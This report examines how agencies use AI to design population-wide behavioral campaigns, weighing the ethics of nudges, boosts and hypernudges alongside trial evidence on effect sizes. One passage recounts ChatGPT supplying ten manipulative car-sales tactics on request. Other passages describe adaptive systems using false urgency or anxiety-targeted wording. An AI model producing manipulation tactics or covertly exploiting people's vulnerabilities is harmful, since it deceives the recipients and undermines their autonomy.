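# Governing AI systems that design behavioral interventions for whole populations

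## How AI came into the design of public behavior campaigns

A behavioral intervention is an attempt to change what people do through a message, a default, an incentive or a rule. Health services use them to raise vaccination rates, utilities to cut electricity demand on winter evenings, and tax authorities to get correct returns on time. Since about 2010, many governments have had specialist teams for this work. AI systems can now draft messages, sort recipients, predict reactions and, in some designs, decide what to send next.

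Choice architecture is the way a form, letter or website presents options. An energy supplier creates one whether it lists its green tariff first, with the box already ticked, or lists it last. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that shifts behavior without removing options or greatly changing their cost. For example, a clinic nudges its patients when it writes to them with a flu appointment already booked instead of inviting them to call. They can still cancel, and the shot costs the same. Fining patients who stay away would not be a nudge, because it would make that option more expensive.

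A boost builds a person's own skill at making decisions. For example, a health service might teach people to ask what a risk doubled from when they see a headline saying it has doubled, because an increase from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 is much smaller than one from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10. That skill should outlast the campaign and carry over to other headlines. According to *Behavioural public policy* (2025), an overview from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, boosts belong to a newer set of tools that reflect ethical concern about nudging.

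Mechanism design means designing rules and incentives so that people pursuing their own aims produce a desired result. Suppose a utility pays households for the electricity they save during peak hours, and measures the savings against each household's use in the previous week. A household can then earn more by running its dryer throughout that week. A mechanism designer looks for a rule that removes this incentive, such as measuring savings against the use of similar homes nearby.

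### Behavioral units from 2010 to 2026

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge* made the idea popular in 2008, and tight public budgets made it attractive to politicians. In *Nudge or tax?*, Harford (2026) recalls a talk that David Cameron gave a few months before becoming Britain's prime minister. Cameron opened by asking "How do we make things better without spending more money?", and behavioral science was among his answers.

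The UK government set up the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), the country's original "nudge unit," in 2010. It was the best known of the early behavioral units, which are teams in or near government that design and test behavioral interventions. In 2014 it became a company owned jointly by the Cabinet Office, its employees and the innovation charity Nesta. Nesta has owned all of it since December 2021, so a British agency that wants BIT's help hires an outside contractor. BIT earns consultancy revenue, and Nesta reinvests the profits in both organizations. The team has grown from seven people to more than 200, according to *BIT*, a profile on the jobs site Impactpool.

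The United States had two federal behavioral science units, and only one survives. President Obama established the White House Social and Behavioral Sciences Team by executive order in September 2015. It stopped work in January 2017, and an article excerpted by The Living Library described it as "currently lying fallow". The surviving unit, the Office of Evaluation Sciences (OES), sits in the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that runs federal buildings and purchasing. J-PAL's *A federal office to bolster evidence-based policymaking* credits OES with over ninety evaluations across twenty agencies since 2015. The office was still hiring in mid-2026. Its *Apply for an OES Evaluation Fellowship!* (2026) offered terms of at least a year and listed an evaluation of generative AI chat tools among the office's projects. Its formal name is now the Evaluation Sciences Division, according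 to GSA's *OGP MD Evaluation Sciences Division (OES)*.

Evaluation capacity around OES has shrunk, though. The Data Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes the use of data in government, listed evaluation units closed or emptied at the Social Security Administration, the Small Business Administration, the Department of Education and elsewhere. In a joint statement with Results for America, the Data Foundation (2026) said that the restructuring of another office, which did research for the Administration for Children and Families, effectively dismantled it. In its capacity assessment for 2026, GSA found strong support for evidence but too few available staff and too little expertise. OES can still run a trial for another agency, but that agency may have no one left to request it.

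Australia's counterpart, the Behavioural Economics Team of the Australian Government (BETA), works within the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. At BETA's 2024 conference, managing director Susan Calvert said the team had tried to speed up its literature reviews with large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text to write and analyze language. BETA's *Session 1* describes the result as "mixed success".

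The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, tracks behavioral science teams around the world and brings them together. It reports that it surveyed 60 government institutions in 23 countries in 2016, and that its surveys from 2021 to 2023 drew answers from 202 teams in 58 countries. Its online map has since grown to over 300 institutions, more than 200 of them inside governments. Faisal Naru, a specialist in the spread of these units, gives a much higher figure of over 630 in Behavioral Grooves' *Our Best Hope for Global Change*. The totals are hard to compare because the OECD relies partly on what teams report about themselves, but both suggest rapid growth. Despite this growth, the profession remains poorly connected. In Behavioural Public Policy Blog's *Beyond individual skills* (2026), Nia Coupe describes British behavioral research as fragmented, with little opportunity for academics,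 civil servants and commercial researchers to share what they learn.

### The steps of an intervention

A hypothetical health agency is responsible for 2 million adults, 30% of whom (600,000) would get a flu vaccination this winter without any prompting. The agency plans to raise that share by sending text messages drafted by an LLM. It will measure the gain in percentage points (pp), the arithmetic difference between two percentages, so a rise from 30% to 32% is 2 pp. Each point represents 20,000 people. If 640,000 adults are vaccinated by the end of winter, the campaign caused 40,000 of those vaccinations, because the other 600,000 would have happened anyway.

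The work runs through seven steps, and AI has some possible use at each.

| Step | What the agency does | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Names the behavior, the people and the deadline | Summarize research; find groups with low uptake |
| Instrument | Chooses between a text, a booked appointment, a voucher or longer clinic hours | Sort likely barriers and suggest remedies |
| Draft | Writes several variants, that is, versions of the message | Produce dozens, in several languages and reading levels |
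| Pretest | Shows drafts to a small group and removes what confuses or offends | Simulate readers' reactions |
| Field trial | Sends variants to randomly chosen adults and compares the results | Assign recipients and follow results as they arrive |
| Rollout | Sends the chosen message to everyone who should have it | Pick the wording, hour or recipient; answer replies |
| Measurement | Counts vaccinations and looks for harm | Link records and sort complaints |

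An A/B test randomly assigns real people to two or more variants and compares the results. It can show which text did better without showing whether either did any good, so the trial also needs a comparator, which is whatever people outside the tested intervention receive instead, such as last year's letter or nothing. An agency in a hurry will be tempted to measure clicks on a booking link, which arrive within minutes, rather than vaccination records, which take weeks. Clicks are a proxy outcome, a measure that is easy to collect and stands in for the result that matters. The Office of Evaluation Sciences (OES) follows a similar sequence. Its *Evaluations* lists six steps, one of which is to analyze results using existing administrative data.

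Officials are poor at predicting how the later steps will turn out. In Nesta's *Four big shifts*, BIT's Michael Hallsworth cites education leaders who overestimated parents' uptake of a new school text service by 38 percentage points. In the flu campaign, an error that large would mean overestimating uptake by 760,000 people.

Most of the AI uses that behavioral units have described are in the early steps of campaign design. At the 2024 Australian conference, Bowen Fung of BIT demonstrated a customized chatbot called PersonifAI. A user names a target behavior, and the chatbot generates about four personas with their motives, barriers and biases. In Fung's example, the target behavior was audiologists adopting a new diagnostic tool, and one persona was a "cautious validator" who wants proof that the tool is robust. A second BIT method produces attention maps that predict where a reader will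 look on a letter or web page. Fung cautioned that the personas do not replace research with the community in question, and that the attention maps show an average viewer, so they may be wrong for someone with impaired sight.

The United Arab Emirates went further and used AI to pretest messages. Its Behavioural Science Group predicted people's responses using synthetic participants, which are LLMs prompted or trained to answer as a given person might. According to OECD's *Behavioural science*, the simulated people identified the most effective messages but often overestimated the size of the effect. With this method, the flu agency might pick the right text message but budget for more vaccinations than people end up getting.

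### Three degrees of AI involvement

"AI-designed campaign" can mean quite different arrangements, and the difference lies mainly in what an official has seen before a message reaches a citizen.

In the most limited arrangement, AI writes drafts for an official to review. The flu agency asks a model for twenty texts, and a staff member discards fifteen, then corrects and approves the rest. A named person has therefore read every text the agency sends. UK government communicators work this way with Assist, an in-house drafting tool. The risks are errors that a careless editor misses, such as a wrong clinic address or a plausible but false claim about the vaccine.

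AI can also select or personalize messages under fixed rules. For example, an agency approves six texts and a procedure for matching them to people. A model estimates from age and past appointments who is likely to forget and who is likely to worry about side effects, and each adult gets the corresponding text. Officials can still read all six texts and inspect the procedure, but they no longer review which text each person gets. A text that is harmless in itself may systematically go to the wrong people or never reach some group.

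In the most automated campaigns, AI writes, tests and replaces message variants by itself. An official sets a goal and some limits, and the system sends out its first texts, measures the responses, drops the texts that do poorly and writes new ones. It may use a bandit algorithm, which sends the variants that seem to work to more people while it is still learning. By the third week, some adults may be reading a sentence that nobody at the agency has seen. The choice of outcome also matters more here, because a system that learns from clicks will get better at producing clicks, even if clinic visits don't increase.

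The last two arrangements predate LLMs. Health trials had already used recommender systems, which select content for each user, and reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its actions according to the results. LLMs made it easier to write new wording and keep replacing it. The use of AI seems to be most advanced where the stakes for the public are lowest. *Rethinking the public health research ecosystem in the era of artificial intelligence*, a review of AI's maturity across public health research, rates evidence synthesis as "operational" but the adjustment of strategies during delivery as only "emerging", with evidence limited to technical feasibility.

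### How common such use is

The most direct attempt to find out how AI is used in public health practice is a scoping review, which maps published work without pooling the results. For *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice*, Harrison, Tatton and colleagues (2026) screened 5,400 records, read 155 reports in full and kept 8. Three concern chatbots. One helps mothers in Texas use a nutrition program, one answered health questions for the World Health Organization (WHO), and one telephones socially isolated people in South Korea. Two concern symptom checkers, two concern software for reviewing research, and one concerns forecasts of demand for health services. None concerns a system that drafts persuasive messages for a whole population or decides who should get them.

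Health agencies may use AI more than the review's count of eight suggests, because its selection rules were narrow. The search ended on July 24, 2025, fifteen months before the review appeared, so it covers nothing published in between. The review excluded clinical settings, which might well have ruled out a flu text sent by a health service. It also excluded tools that researchers had trialled but no one had used in practice, even if the trial was randomized. Outbreaks were excluded too, although three of the remaining reports deal with tools for COVID-19 or mpox, which suggests that this rule was hard to apply. The review did not cover energy or tax campaigns.

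The review also covers only work that people wrote up. All eight reports came from larger public health organizations, and Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that smaller teams may use AI without publishing. A survey of 188 British public health specialists, conducted between December 2024 and March 2025, offers some evidence that individuals do. Roy-Highley, Oskrochi and colleagues report in *An opportunity to seize or a threat to mitigate?* that about 54% were at an "early tinkering" stage with generative AI, largely through personal accounts and on their own initiative, and 78% knew of no relevant guidelines. Respondents were volunteers and probably keener on AI than their colleagues, so the true share may have been lower. Even so, someone could draft a flu text in a private chatbot account without leaving any record in the agency's files or in a journal.

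The review does establish a narrower point, that an official looking for published experience to copy will find very little. A companion review by the same group found 67 reports discussing 44 potential uses of AI in public health. The few accounts of real use are mixed. Researchers tested the WHO chatbot with ten pieces of health misinformation and judged the chatbot a "potential threat to erode trust in the WHO". Korean agency workers liked the telephone system's wider reach, but they had to call back people who did not pick up. The workers thought some of these people disliked talking to a machine.

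*The roles of AI in public health* (Harrison, 2026) summarizes companion reviews of randomized trials, with 4 trials on alcohol, 12 on smoking and 17 on physical inactivity. The reviews found no strong evidence that AI assistance helped, whether it was added to an existing program or compared with no program, and most of the trials had a high risk of bias. None of the trials tested an LLM, so they do not show whether LLM-written health messages work in these three areas. The reviews did not cover vaccination.

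The flu agency therefore cannot decide on its plan by pointing to what others have done. It has to decide whether it may steer these adults at all, and whether a text is the right tool for people who cannot get to a clinic during working hours. It needs a defensible estimate of how many of the 1.4 million people who would otherwise go without a shot will respond, and a trial that can separate the effect of sending any reminder from the effect of having AI write it. How much the agency lets the AI system do alone affects what the law requires, what the agency must tell recipients, and whether they can refuse to be part of the trial. The agency also needs someone to answer recipients who call to ask why they got the text and who wrote it.

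## Deciding whether steering people toward the goal is justified

The flu agency wants to change what 2 million adults do about their own health, and most of them never asked for its advice. Preventing flu is an easy goal to defend, but steering people toward it is harder to justify, and economists and philosophers have argued about this kind of steering for more than twenty years.

### Why some steering is unavoidable

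In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, the law professor Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler (2003) observed that people's preferences are often ill-formed, so default rules, framing and starting points will affect their choices whether or not anyone intends it. For example, a clinic's booking page has to show some date first. They concluded that because this influence is unavoidable, planners should steer people toward choices that improve their welfare and leave them free to choose otherwise, which they called libertarian paternalism. In their book *Nudge*, published five years later, they added that people should end up better off by their own judgment, which may differ from the planner's.

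Defaults can be powerful. In 2012, British employers began enrolling workers in a pension unless they opted out. Membership of defined contribution schemes grew tenfold between 2011 and 2019, according to *Behavioural public policy*. Many of those workers presumably wanted to save but had never filled in the form. But *Nudge FORGOOD* (Lades and Delaney, 2020) points out that automatic enrollment does not suit everyone. Some households would do better to spend the money on education or health, and inertia may keep them enrolled.

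An essay on the debate site Cato Unbound disputed the claim that paternalism is unavoidable, arguing that "inevitable" is itself a frame and that readers tend to accept a frame without looking for another description. It also warned that small steps add up, as when smoking bans spread from airplanes to bars and restaurants. In an abstract that appears in The Living Library's *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, Sunstein has replied that objecting to choice architecture as such is pointless, but objecting to particular nudges is reasonable.

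His reply works for a booking page but less well for a text campaign, because the page must list something first, while the agency could choose not to send a text. If it sends one, it has to defend that text on its merits.

It is also hard to know what people would judge to be good for them. According to *Debiasing or regularisation?*, Sunstein and Thaler treat inconsistent choices as evidence of error, and steering as a way to help. Someone who means to get a flu shot and forgets has made an error by her own standards, but someone who has read about the vaccine and decided against it has not, even if the agency's doctors think she is wrong. The 1.4 million adults who would otherwise go unvaccinated include both kinds of people, and their vaccination records look the same. A flu shot may also protect the people around the recipient, which can be a good reason to encourage vaccination. That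 reason is separate from the recipient's own welfare, and the agency should say which one it is relying on.

### The objection that nudges bypass reasoning

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch published the best-known objection in 2010, writing that nudges "may threaten the individual's control over her own choosing" (quoted in Gingerich 2015, *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*). An article in The Philosophers' Magazine explains this worry by distinguishing fast, automatic, unconscious mental processes from slow, reflective ones, and says that only the reflective ones can respond to reasons. On this view, an official who relies on people's inertia bypasses their reasoning instead of engaging it with arguments.

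Hausman and Welch anticipated the reply that people's choices are flawed anyway. They argued that even if an unplanned environment would have influenced someone just as strongly, "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another" (quoted by Collins in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*). The dispute is mainly about whether only the outcome and the freedom to refuse matter, or whether it also matters how one person treats another. A deliberate default can be worse than an accidental one with the same result only if that treatment matters.

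One answer from defenders of nudging is that rational persuasion is never pure, since a doctor's smile or air of authority may persuade more than the doctor's argument. Hausman and Welch grant this but insist that persuasion and nudging still differ greatly in aim and attitude. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that a person can respond to a nudge and still reason well. However, he thinks this raises another worry, because a designer can rely on people to guide themselves toward the designer's ends. A recipient might reason clearly about everything in a text and still be misled by whoever decided what to leave out.

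Lades and Delaney narrow the objection by separating nudges that work through automatic responses from nudges that make deliberation easier. They are mostly concerned about the automatic kind, and consider warnings and disclosure requirements inherently respectful. Hausman (2018) also leaves room for steering, describing a domain in which paternalistic policy is "an attractive option".

A separate objection is that nudges give governments uncontrolled power over citizens. Voters can see a tax or a mandate and punish the politicians who imposed it, but they may never notice a nudge. Schmidt's *Power to Nudge* answers that this power can be controlled democratically, but this defends only agencies that submit their nudges to such control.

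In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), Sunstein called an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. By this standard, a text that gives a clinic's opening hours is not manipulative, while an image chosen to overwhelm thought may be. The standard is hard to apply because nobody has a scale for "sufficiently". Laws against manipulation use narrower tests.

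*Manipulation as Theft* (2022) gives two grounds for a moral right against manipulation. Manipulation insults people's dignity and autonomy, and it tends to make them worse off because it replaces the choice of someone who knows her own situation with that of an outsider who knows less. The second ground is an empirical claim, and it becomes weaker if the outsider has an AI system that predicts her behavior well.

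### Boosts and "nudge plus" as alternatives

Some researchers would rather avoid the problem by choosing a different kind of intervention. *Nudging and Boosting* (2017), by the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff, argues for boosts. For example, the flu agency could show people how to compare the vaccine's side effects with the complications of flu by counting both per 1,000 adults. A boost only works if the person cooperates, so it is difficult to boost people without their knowledge.

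Boosts take time and effort, however, and a flu campaign has only a few weeks. They also leave the outcome open, since some people will use their new skill to conclude that they don't need the shot. A boost therefore suits only an agency that can accept that conclusion.

Sanchayan Banerjee and Peter John proposed a compromise in *Nudge plus*, a paper in *Behavioural Public Policy*, that keeps the nudge and adds a prompt to reflect on it. The agency might book an appointment for a patient and write, "We reserved a time because many people forget. Do you want to keep it?" The patient still benefits from the default and also knows why it is there.

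The obvious reply is that having to reflect burdens some people more than others. Lades and Delaney note that people struggling to make ends meet already have busy minds, so requiring an active decision may improve the choices of comfortable people and worsen those of poor people. Simplification or a default may then be fairer. A good compromise for the flu agency would be to keep the extra question optional, so that a patient who ignores it still has her appointment.

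### Yeung's argument against the "hypernudge"

Well before LLMs were in common use, the legal scholar Karen Yeung argued that software had changed the nature of nudging. *'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2016) compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances, and works the same way every day. The app suggests a route to each driver, and if the driver ignores it, the app works out another from the car's new position and the current traffic.

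She calls this a hypernudge. The system adjusts what a person sees based on how that person behaves, sends data back to the designer for other uses, and adjusts again based on trends across the population. In a flu campaign, if an adult ignored Monday's text, that would help determine what she and thousands of others received on Thursday.

Yeung draws on three criticisms of nudging. The designer may have bad motives. Even a well-meaning designer may deceive people by exploiting their cognitive weaknesses. And people cannot examine the influence, because it is built into complex algorithms that companies often protect as trade secrets. She finds these problems more troubling at scale, since one algorithm can affect millions of people at once.

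Yeung does not think consent solves the problem. She cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy one encounters would take 244 hours a year. Facebook claimed consent under its terms of service when it altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to study their emotions, though none of them could reasonably have expected such an experiment. Yeung also argues that permission to use someone's data is not permission to deceive them. She imagines a cafeteria with a sign explaining that the healthier dishes are displayed more prominently. The sign might remove the secrecy, but she expects it would also interfere with the effect. Lades and Delaney cite experiments on defaults in which disclosure did not reduce the effect.

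Yeung was writing about companies that sell advertising, so her argument needs adjusting for a public agency. The flu agency does not profit when people spend longer on their phones, and it answers to elected politicians, so the worry about motive is weaker. The worry about hidden influence is just as strong. People may even find it harder to leave, because closing a Facebook account is easier than finding another public health agency.

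### Sunstein's case for "choice engines"

Sunstein draws nearly the opposite lesson from personalization. In *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules* (2012), he argues that differences between people count against a single default for everyone. In *Brave new world?* (2025), he proposes AI-powered "choice engines" that could help people overcome missing information and behavioral biases while leaving them free to choose. For example, someone shopping for a car would describe her needs and see a few options labeled good, better and best.

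In a 2024 draft of the same article, he starts from evidence of problems with mass campaigns. Calorie labels seem to affect people without self-control problems more than the people they are meant to help. Home energy reports save households money on average, but some households would pay not to receive them. In a study of graphic warnings on sugary drinks, the average participant would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing them. An intervention can therefore change behavior as intended and still leave people worse off overall.

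A choice engine for flu shots could ask when someone is free, whether she has any allergies and whether she wants reminders. It would then suggest a suitable time and place, so a night-shift worker would not have to read about 10 a.m. appointments.

Sunstein acknowledges that a choice engine may have too little information about a person, that it may be biased, and that its owner may be motivated by money. In 2024 he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car and received ten tactics, along with some remarks about ethics that a seller could easily ignore. In *Algorithmic Harm*, Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) add that unsophisticated consumers are especially vulnerable, and that greater personalization is largely responsible for both the benefits and the harms.

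Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. Classical liberals defended free choice partly because they thought the chooser knows best. If a machine knows better, that reason no longer holds, even though nobody has formally taken away the freedom to choose. In *Liberal AI* (2026), Sunstein answers that people care about different things, so a good system should preserve a high degree of choice. For example, a car shopper must still be able to pick a different car from the one the system suggests, however well it has predicted her needs.

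The two positions are closer than they seem because they concern different uses of AI, though the same model could serve both. A person who consults a choice engine asks for advice, says what she cares about and sees a recommendation. With a hypernudge, the system infers what will influence someone and acts on that inference without any of these steps.

### Which premises evidence could settle

Yeung's 2016 claim that adaptive steering is extraordinarily powerful is empirical, but she asserted it more than she measured it. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) now provides some support, citing experiments in which prominent LLMs persuaded people better than humans did, even when the humans had an incentive to succeed. These experiments don't show that a single text message has the same power.

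Sunstein's argument depends on two empirical premises, that people make mistakes they would want to correct and that the system can tell one person's needs from another's. Research on car buyers is divided on whether they make such mistakes. One study cited in his draft found that buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as if it were only 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price, while others found that buyers pay close attention to fuel economy.

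No trial can show whether deliberately influencing people wrongs them even when it helps them, or whether knowing more about them gives an official the right to steer them. An agency has to take a position on both questions and defend it publicly.

### Questions for the official who approves the text

The arguments above can be summarized as five questions, which the table lists alongside two existing checklists. FORGOOD is Lades and Delaney's mnemonic for fairness, openness, respect, goals, opinions, options and delegation. The OECD's *Good Practice Principles for Ethical Behavioural Science in Public Policy* (2022) contains thirteen principles, ranging from choosing the problem to handling public feedback.

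| Question | What the official should be able to show | Closest part of FORGOOD | Closest OECD principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose goal is it? | Who benefits, and evidence that recipients share the aim | Goals, opinions | Clear criteria for public welfare; involvement of those affected |
| Who authorized it? | A named person with the legal power to decide | Delegation | Accountability to the public |
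| Would it survive being explained? | A true sentence saying why this person got this wording | Openness | Transparency about purpose |
| How easy is refusal? | The steps needed to ignore it, decline or stop further texts | Respect | Informed consent when necessary |
| Who bears the cost of error? | Likely harms, by group, and a plan for stopping | Fairness | Risk protocols; fairness, equality and dignity |

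The question about explanation is the most useful for AI-written messages. Lades and Delaney distinguish a policy that officials announce publicly from one whose influence a watchful person could notice. A press release about "personalized reminders" might meet the first standard but not the second. LSE's *Corporations FORGOOD* (2023), a version of their framework for companies, includes a "front page test" of public opinion. An official can apply a stricter test by writing the explanation into the message itself and asking whether the agency would still send it.

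In Thaler and Sunstein's definition, quoted in *Libertarian Paternalism* (2016), a nudge "must be easy and cheap to avoid". But Lades and Delaney warn that busy people may not realize they have a choice, so a legal right to cancel an appointment is not enough if the message doesn't mention it.

Authorization is more complicated when the AI keeps rewriting the message, because an official who approved six texts in October has not approved a seventh written later. The OECD asks whether adapting or scaling an intervention raises new ethical concerns, and this question comes up daily if the system adapts every day. *Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Santilli, Alipour and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes building ethics and fairness checks into the software. Such checks could block forbidden kinds of wording, but a person with authority still has to decide what to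 forbid.

Unlike the five questions, both checklists cover whether a different policy would be better. If people miss their flu shots because clinics close at five, the agency should extend the hours before it works on the wording of its messages. The OECD also asks teams to register their research plans in advance and to share null results.

Neither checklist is enough to settle whether an intervention is justified. Lades and Delaney say they do not consider trade-offs between their dimensions, and the OECD's form lets an official mark each principle "yes", "no" or "in progress". A team could tick every box and still send a bad text message, so a reviewer should ask for the written reasons behind the ticks.

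### A plain reminder

Suppose the first text reads, "Flu shots are free at Elm Street clinic until December 20. Reply BOOK for a time or STOP for no more reminders." The agency can easily explain that it sent the text because its records show no flu shot for the recipient this season. The text helps people who want the vaccine, and anyone else can ignore it or end the reminders with one word.

Most errors will do little harm, such as sending a pointless message to someone who had the shot at a pharmacy. The larger risk, which Lades and Delaney raise about nudges in general, is that a successful nudge may overload a service and harm its existing users. The 600,000 adults who would have come anyway could face longer waits, so the agency should check clinic capacity before it sends anything. Once it has done that, the reminder is justified on nearly any of the views above.

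### A fear appeal, and the British dispute over COVID-19

The second text reads, "Flu kills. Don't make your family pay for your delay." A message can frighten people without manipulating them. Flu does kill people, and it is reasonable to fear a real danger. A message becomes manipulative when it causes more fear than the recipient's risk warrants, or when it uses guilt in place of information.

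People in Britain argued about this during the pandemic. On March 22, 2020, the day before the first national lockdown, SPI-B, a group of behavioral scientists advising the government, wrote that a substantial number of people did not feel sufficiently threatened. The group advised using "hard-hitting emotional messaging" to raise the sense of personal threat among the complacent, and said the messages must also make clear what people could do to reduce the danger. In January 2021 the government ran advertisements that showed patients in oxygen masks and challenged viewers to look them in the eyes.

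Critics saw this as manipulation by the state. Laura Dodsworth argued this in her book *A State of Fear* (2021). Simon Ruda, who co-founded the Behavioural Insights Team, wrote in *UnHerd* in 2022 that the level of fear conveyed to the public was the most egregious mistake of the pandemic response. Stephen Reicher and other scientific advisers rejected the blame, arguing in the *BMJ* in 2023 that the government's attempts to frighten people had contradicted the scientific advice.

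The government had a strong goal, preventing deaths and keeping hospitals working, and ministers had the authority to pursue it. The campaign does worse on explanation. SPI-B suggested in its paper that some people might be reassured by the low death rate in their own demographic group. For a healthy 25-year-old, that reassurance had a factual basis. An honest message could have told her that her own risk was low but that she might still infect someone at high risk. A message that raised her sense of personal threat could have left her with a false belief. Neither side can settle the matter by pointing to how well people complied, because new laws, daily death counts and advertising all arrived together.

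The flu agency has a weaker case for using fear than the British government had, since it faces a normal winter and has time to try something gentler. It should also count the people the text would frighten needlessly. If the fear appeal raised uptake by 2 percentage points, 40,000 more adults would get a shot. The other 1.96 million would get the same message and behave no differently, including 600,000 who were going to get vaccinated anyway. The agency should reject this text. It could instead tell recipients the risk for their age group and where to get the vaccine.

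### A text tuned to inferred anxiety

For the third text, a model estimates from a person's records and online behavior that she is anxious, and an LLM writes, "We know you worry about getting ill. Book tonight and you can stop worrying." The clinic has open appointments for weeks, so the word "tonight" creates a false deadline. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) treats this synthetic urgency as manipulation, and recommends audits to make sure a system does not exploit groups more susceptible to a certain tone.

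Removing the false deadline would not make the text message justified. An honest explanation would read, "We chose this wording because our software classified you as an anxious person," and few agencies would be willing to print that. The recipient also can't refuse an inference she doesn't know about, even though she can stop the texts.

Many of the inferences would be wrong. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Marketing for Social Good* reports that researchers predicted people's income from their Facebook activity with a correlation of up to 0.43, which explains at most about 18% of the variation in income. Anxiety may be easier or harder to predict, but even a fairly good model makes many mistakes across a whole population. If 10% of the 2 million adults are highly anxious, and the model identifies 80% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else, it would flag 160,000 people correctly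 and 180,000 incorrectly.

The best defense of the third text borrows from Sunstein. Anxious people may need different information, and an agency that used a model to identify them could at least spare them the fear appeal. The agency can pursue this reasonable aim without guessing at anyone's state of mind. *Using Ultra-Abridged Individual Difference Scales for Personalization in Digital Mental Health* recommends that services explain how they personalize, obtain informed consent and let users decline personalization entirely. The agency could send everyone the plain reminder with one more line, "Reply INFO to read about side effects," so that people who are worried about the vaccine can say so themselves.

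## Estimating what a nudge can achieve at scale

The flu agency has a plain reminder that it can defend, and now has to estimate how many of its 2 million adults will get a shot because of it. The estimate also affects what the agency can expect from AI. If officials believe that any well-designed nudge adds 9 percentage points, they will run a trial too small to detect a 1-point increase, and may then blame the AI system for a result that no wording would have improved.

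### Published trials and complete records

Nudges have much larger effects in trials published in academic journals than in government trials. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared 26 randomized trials from journals with 126 trials by two US behavioral units, the Office of Evaluation Sciences and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team. The units' trials covered over 23 million people, mostly by email, letter or postcard. In the journal trials, the average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points from a base of 26.0%. In the units' trials, it raised take-up by 1.4 points from a base of 17.3%. Both units had kept a record of every trial since 2015, so no one could leave out the trials that failed.

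Small trials help explain why the published figure is so high. According to DellaVigna and Linos, the median nudge in the journals went to 484 people, compared with 10,006 in the units' trials. Suppose that 30% of people act without any prompt. With 484 people in the nudged group and 484 in the comparison group, a difference has to reach about 5.8 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 1.4 points, a trial reaches that threshold only when chance makes the measured effect roughly four times as large. With 10,006 people in each group, the threshold is about 1.3 points.

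This would matter less if researchers published every trial, because lucky and unlucky results would average out. But DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a trial without a significant result was ten times less likely to be published, either because a journal rejected it or because the researchers never wrote it up. When they correct for this, the journal average falls to 3.9 points. Selective publication therefore explains 60 to 70% of the gap between the two sets of trials.

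Most of the rest comes from differences in the interventions. In the journals, 28% of the nudges involved meeting people in person, compared with fewer than 1% of the units' nudges. The in-person nudges in the journals had an average effect of 14.8 points, but an agency that texts 2 million adults cannot meet each of them in person.

DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to guess the average effect in the units' trials. The median academic guessed 4.0 points and the median practitioner guessed 1.95, which was much closer to the actual average. The table applies these figures to the flu campaign.

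| Basis for the estimate | Effect | Extra vaccinations |
|---|---|---|
| The units' trials on health | 0.73 pp | 14,600 |
| All the units' trials | 1.4 pp | 28,000 |
| Practitioners' forecast, rounded | 2.0 pp | 40,000 |
| Journal trials, corrected for selective publication | 3.9 pp | 78,000 |
| Journal trials as published | 8.7 pp | 174,000 |

The agency should start from 1.4 points, though the actual effect could be higher or lower. DellaVigna and Linos consider 1.4 points a likely lower bound for behavioral science, because institutional constraints make the units less likely to use stronger interventions, such as changing a default, and because an agency can adopt the best message from a trial instead of the average one. Reminders and planning prompts also had larger effects than other nudges in the units' trials, at 2.5 points. But half of the units' nudges had an effect of 0.5 points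 or less, and the agency should not adopt a budget that only works if the effect is 8.7 points.

### The dispute over the average nudge

A larger and more disputed review, by Mertens and colleagues (2022) in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*), pooled the literature on choice architecture. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* counts over 440 effect sizes from more than 200 studies in the review. Mertens and colleagues reported an average effect of 0.43 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. If 30% of people would act without a nudge, a d of 0.43 is equivalent to raising that share by about 18 percentage points.

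Six months later, the same journal printed two replies. In one, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the data with a method that combines several models of publication bias and gives more weight to those that predict the data best. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04, and they concluded that no evidence remained that nudges work. For health nudges, the corrected average was 0.01, with moderate evidence that the true average is zero.

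Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages between -0.01 and 0.08. They also pointed out that Mertens and colleagues had calculated adjusted averages, from 0.08 to 0.31 depending on how severe the bias was, but had based their message on the unadjusted one.

Despite the phrase "no evidence," the estimate from Maier and colleagues is about the same size as the one from DellaVigna and Linos. At a 30% baseline, a d of 0.04 is equivalent to about 1.5 percentage points, or 30,000 extra vaccinations in the flu campaign. The two papers disagree over whether the effect could be zero. Maier and colleagues give an interval of 0 to 0.14, which does not exclude zero, while the units' trials do exclude it, at least for the average of the nudges that those two units chose to run. The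 units' trials are also better evidence on this point, because no one has to model the missing trials.

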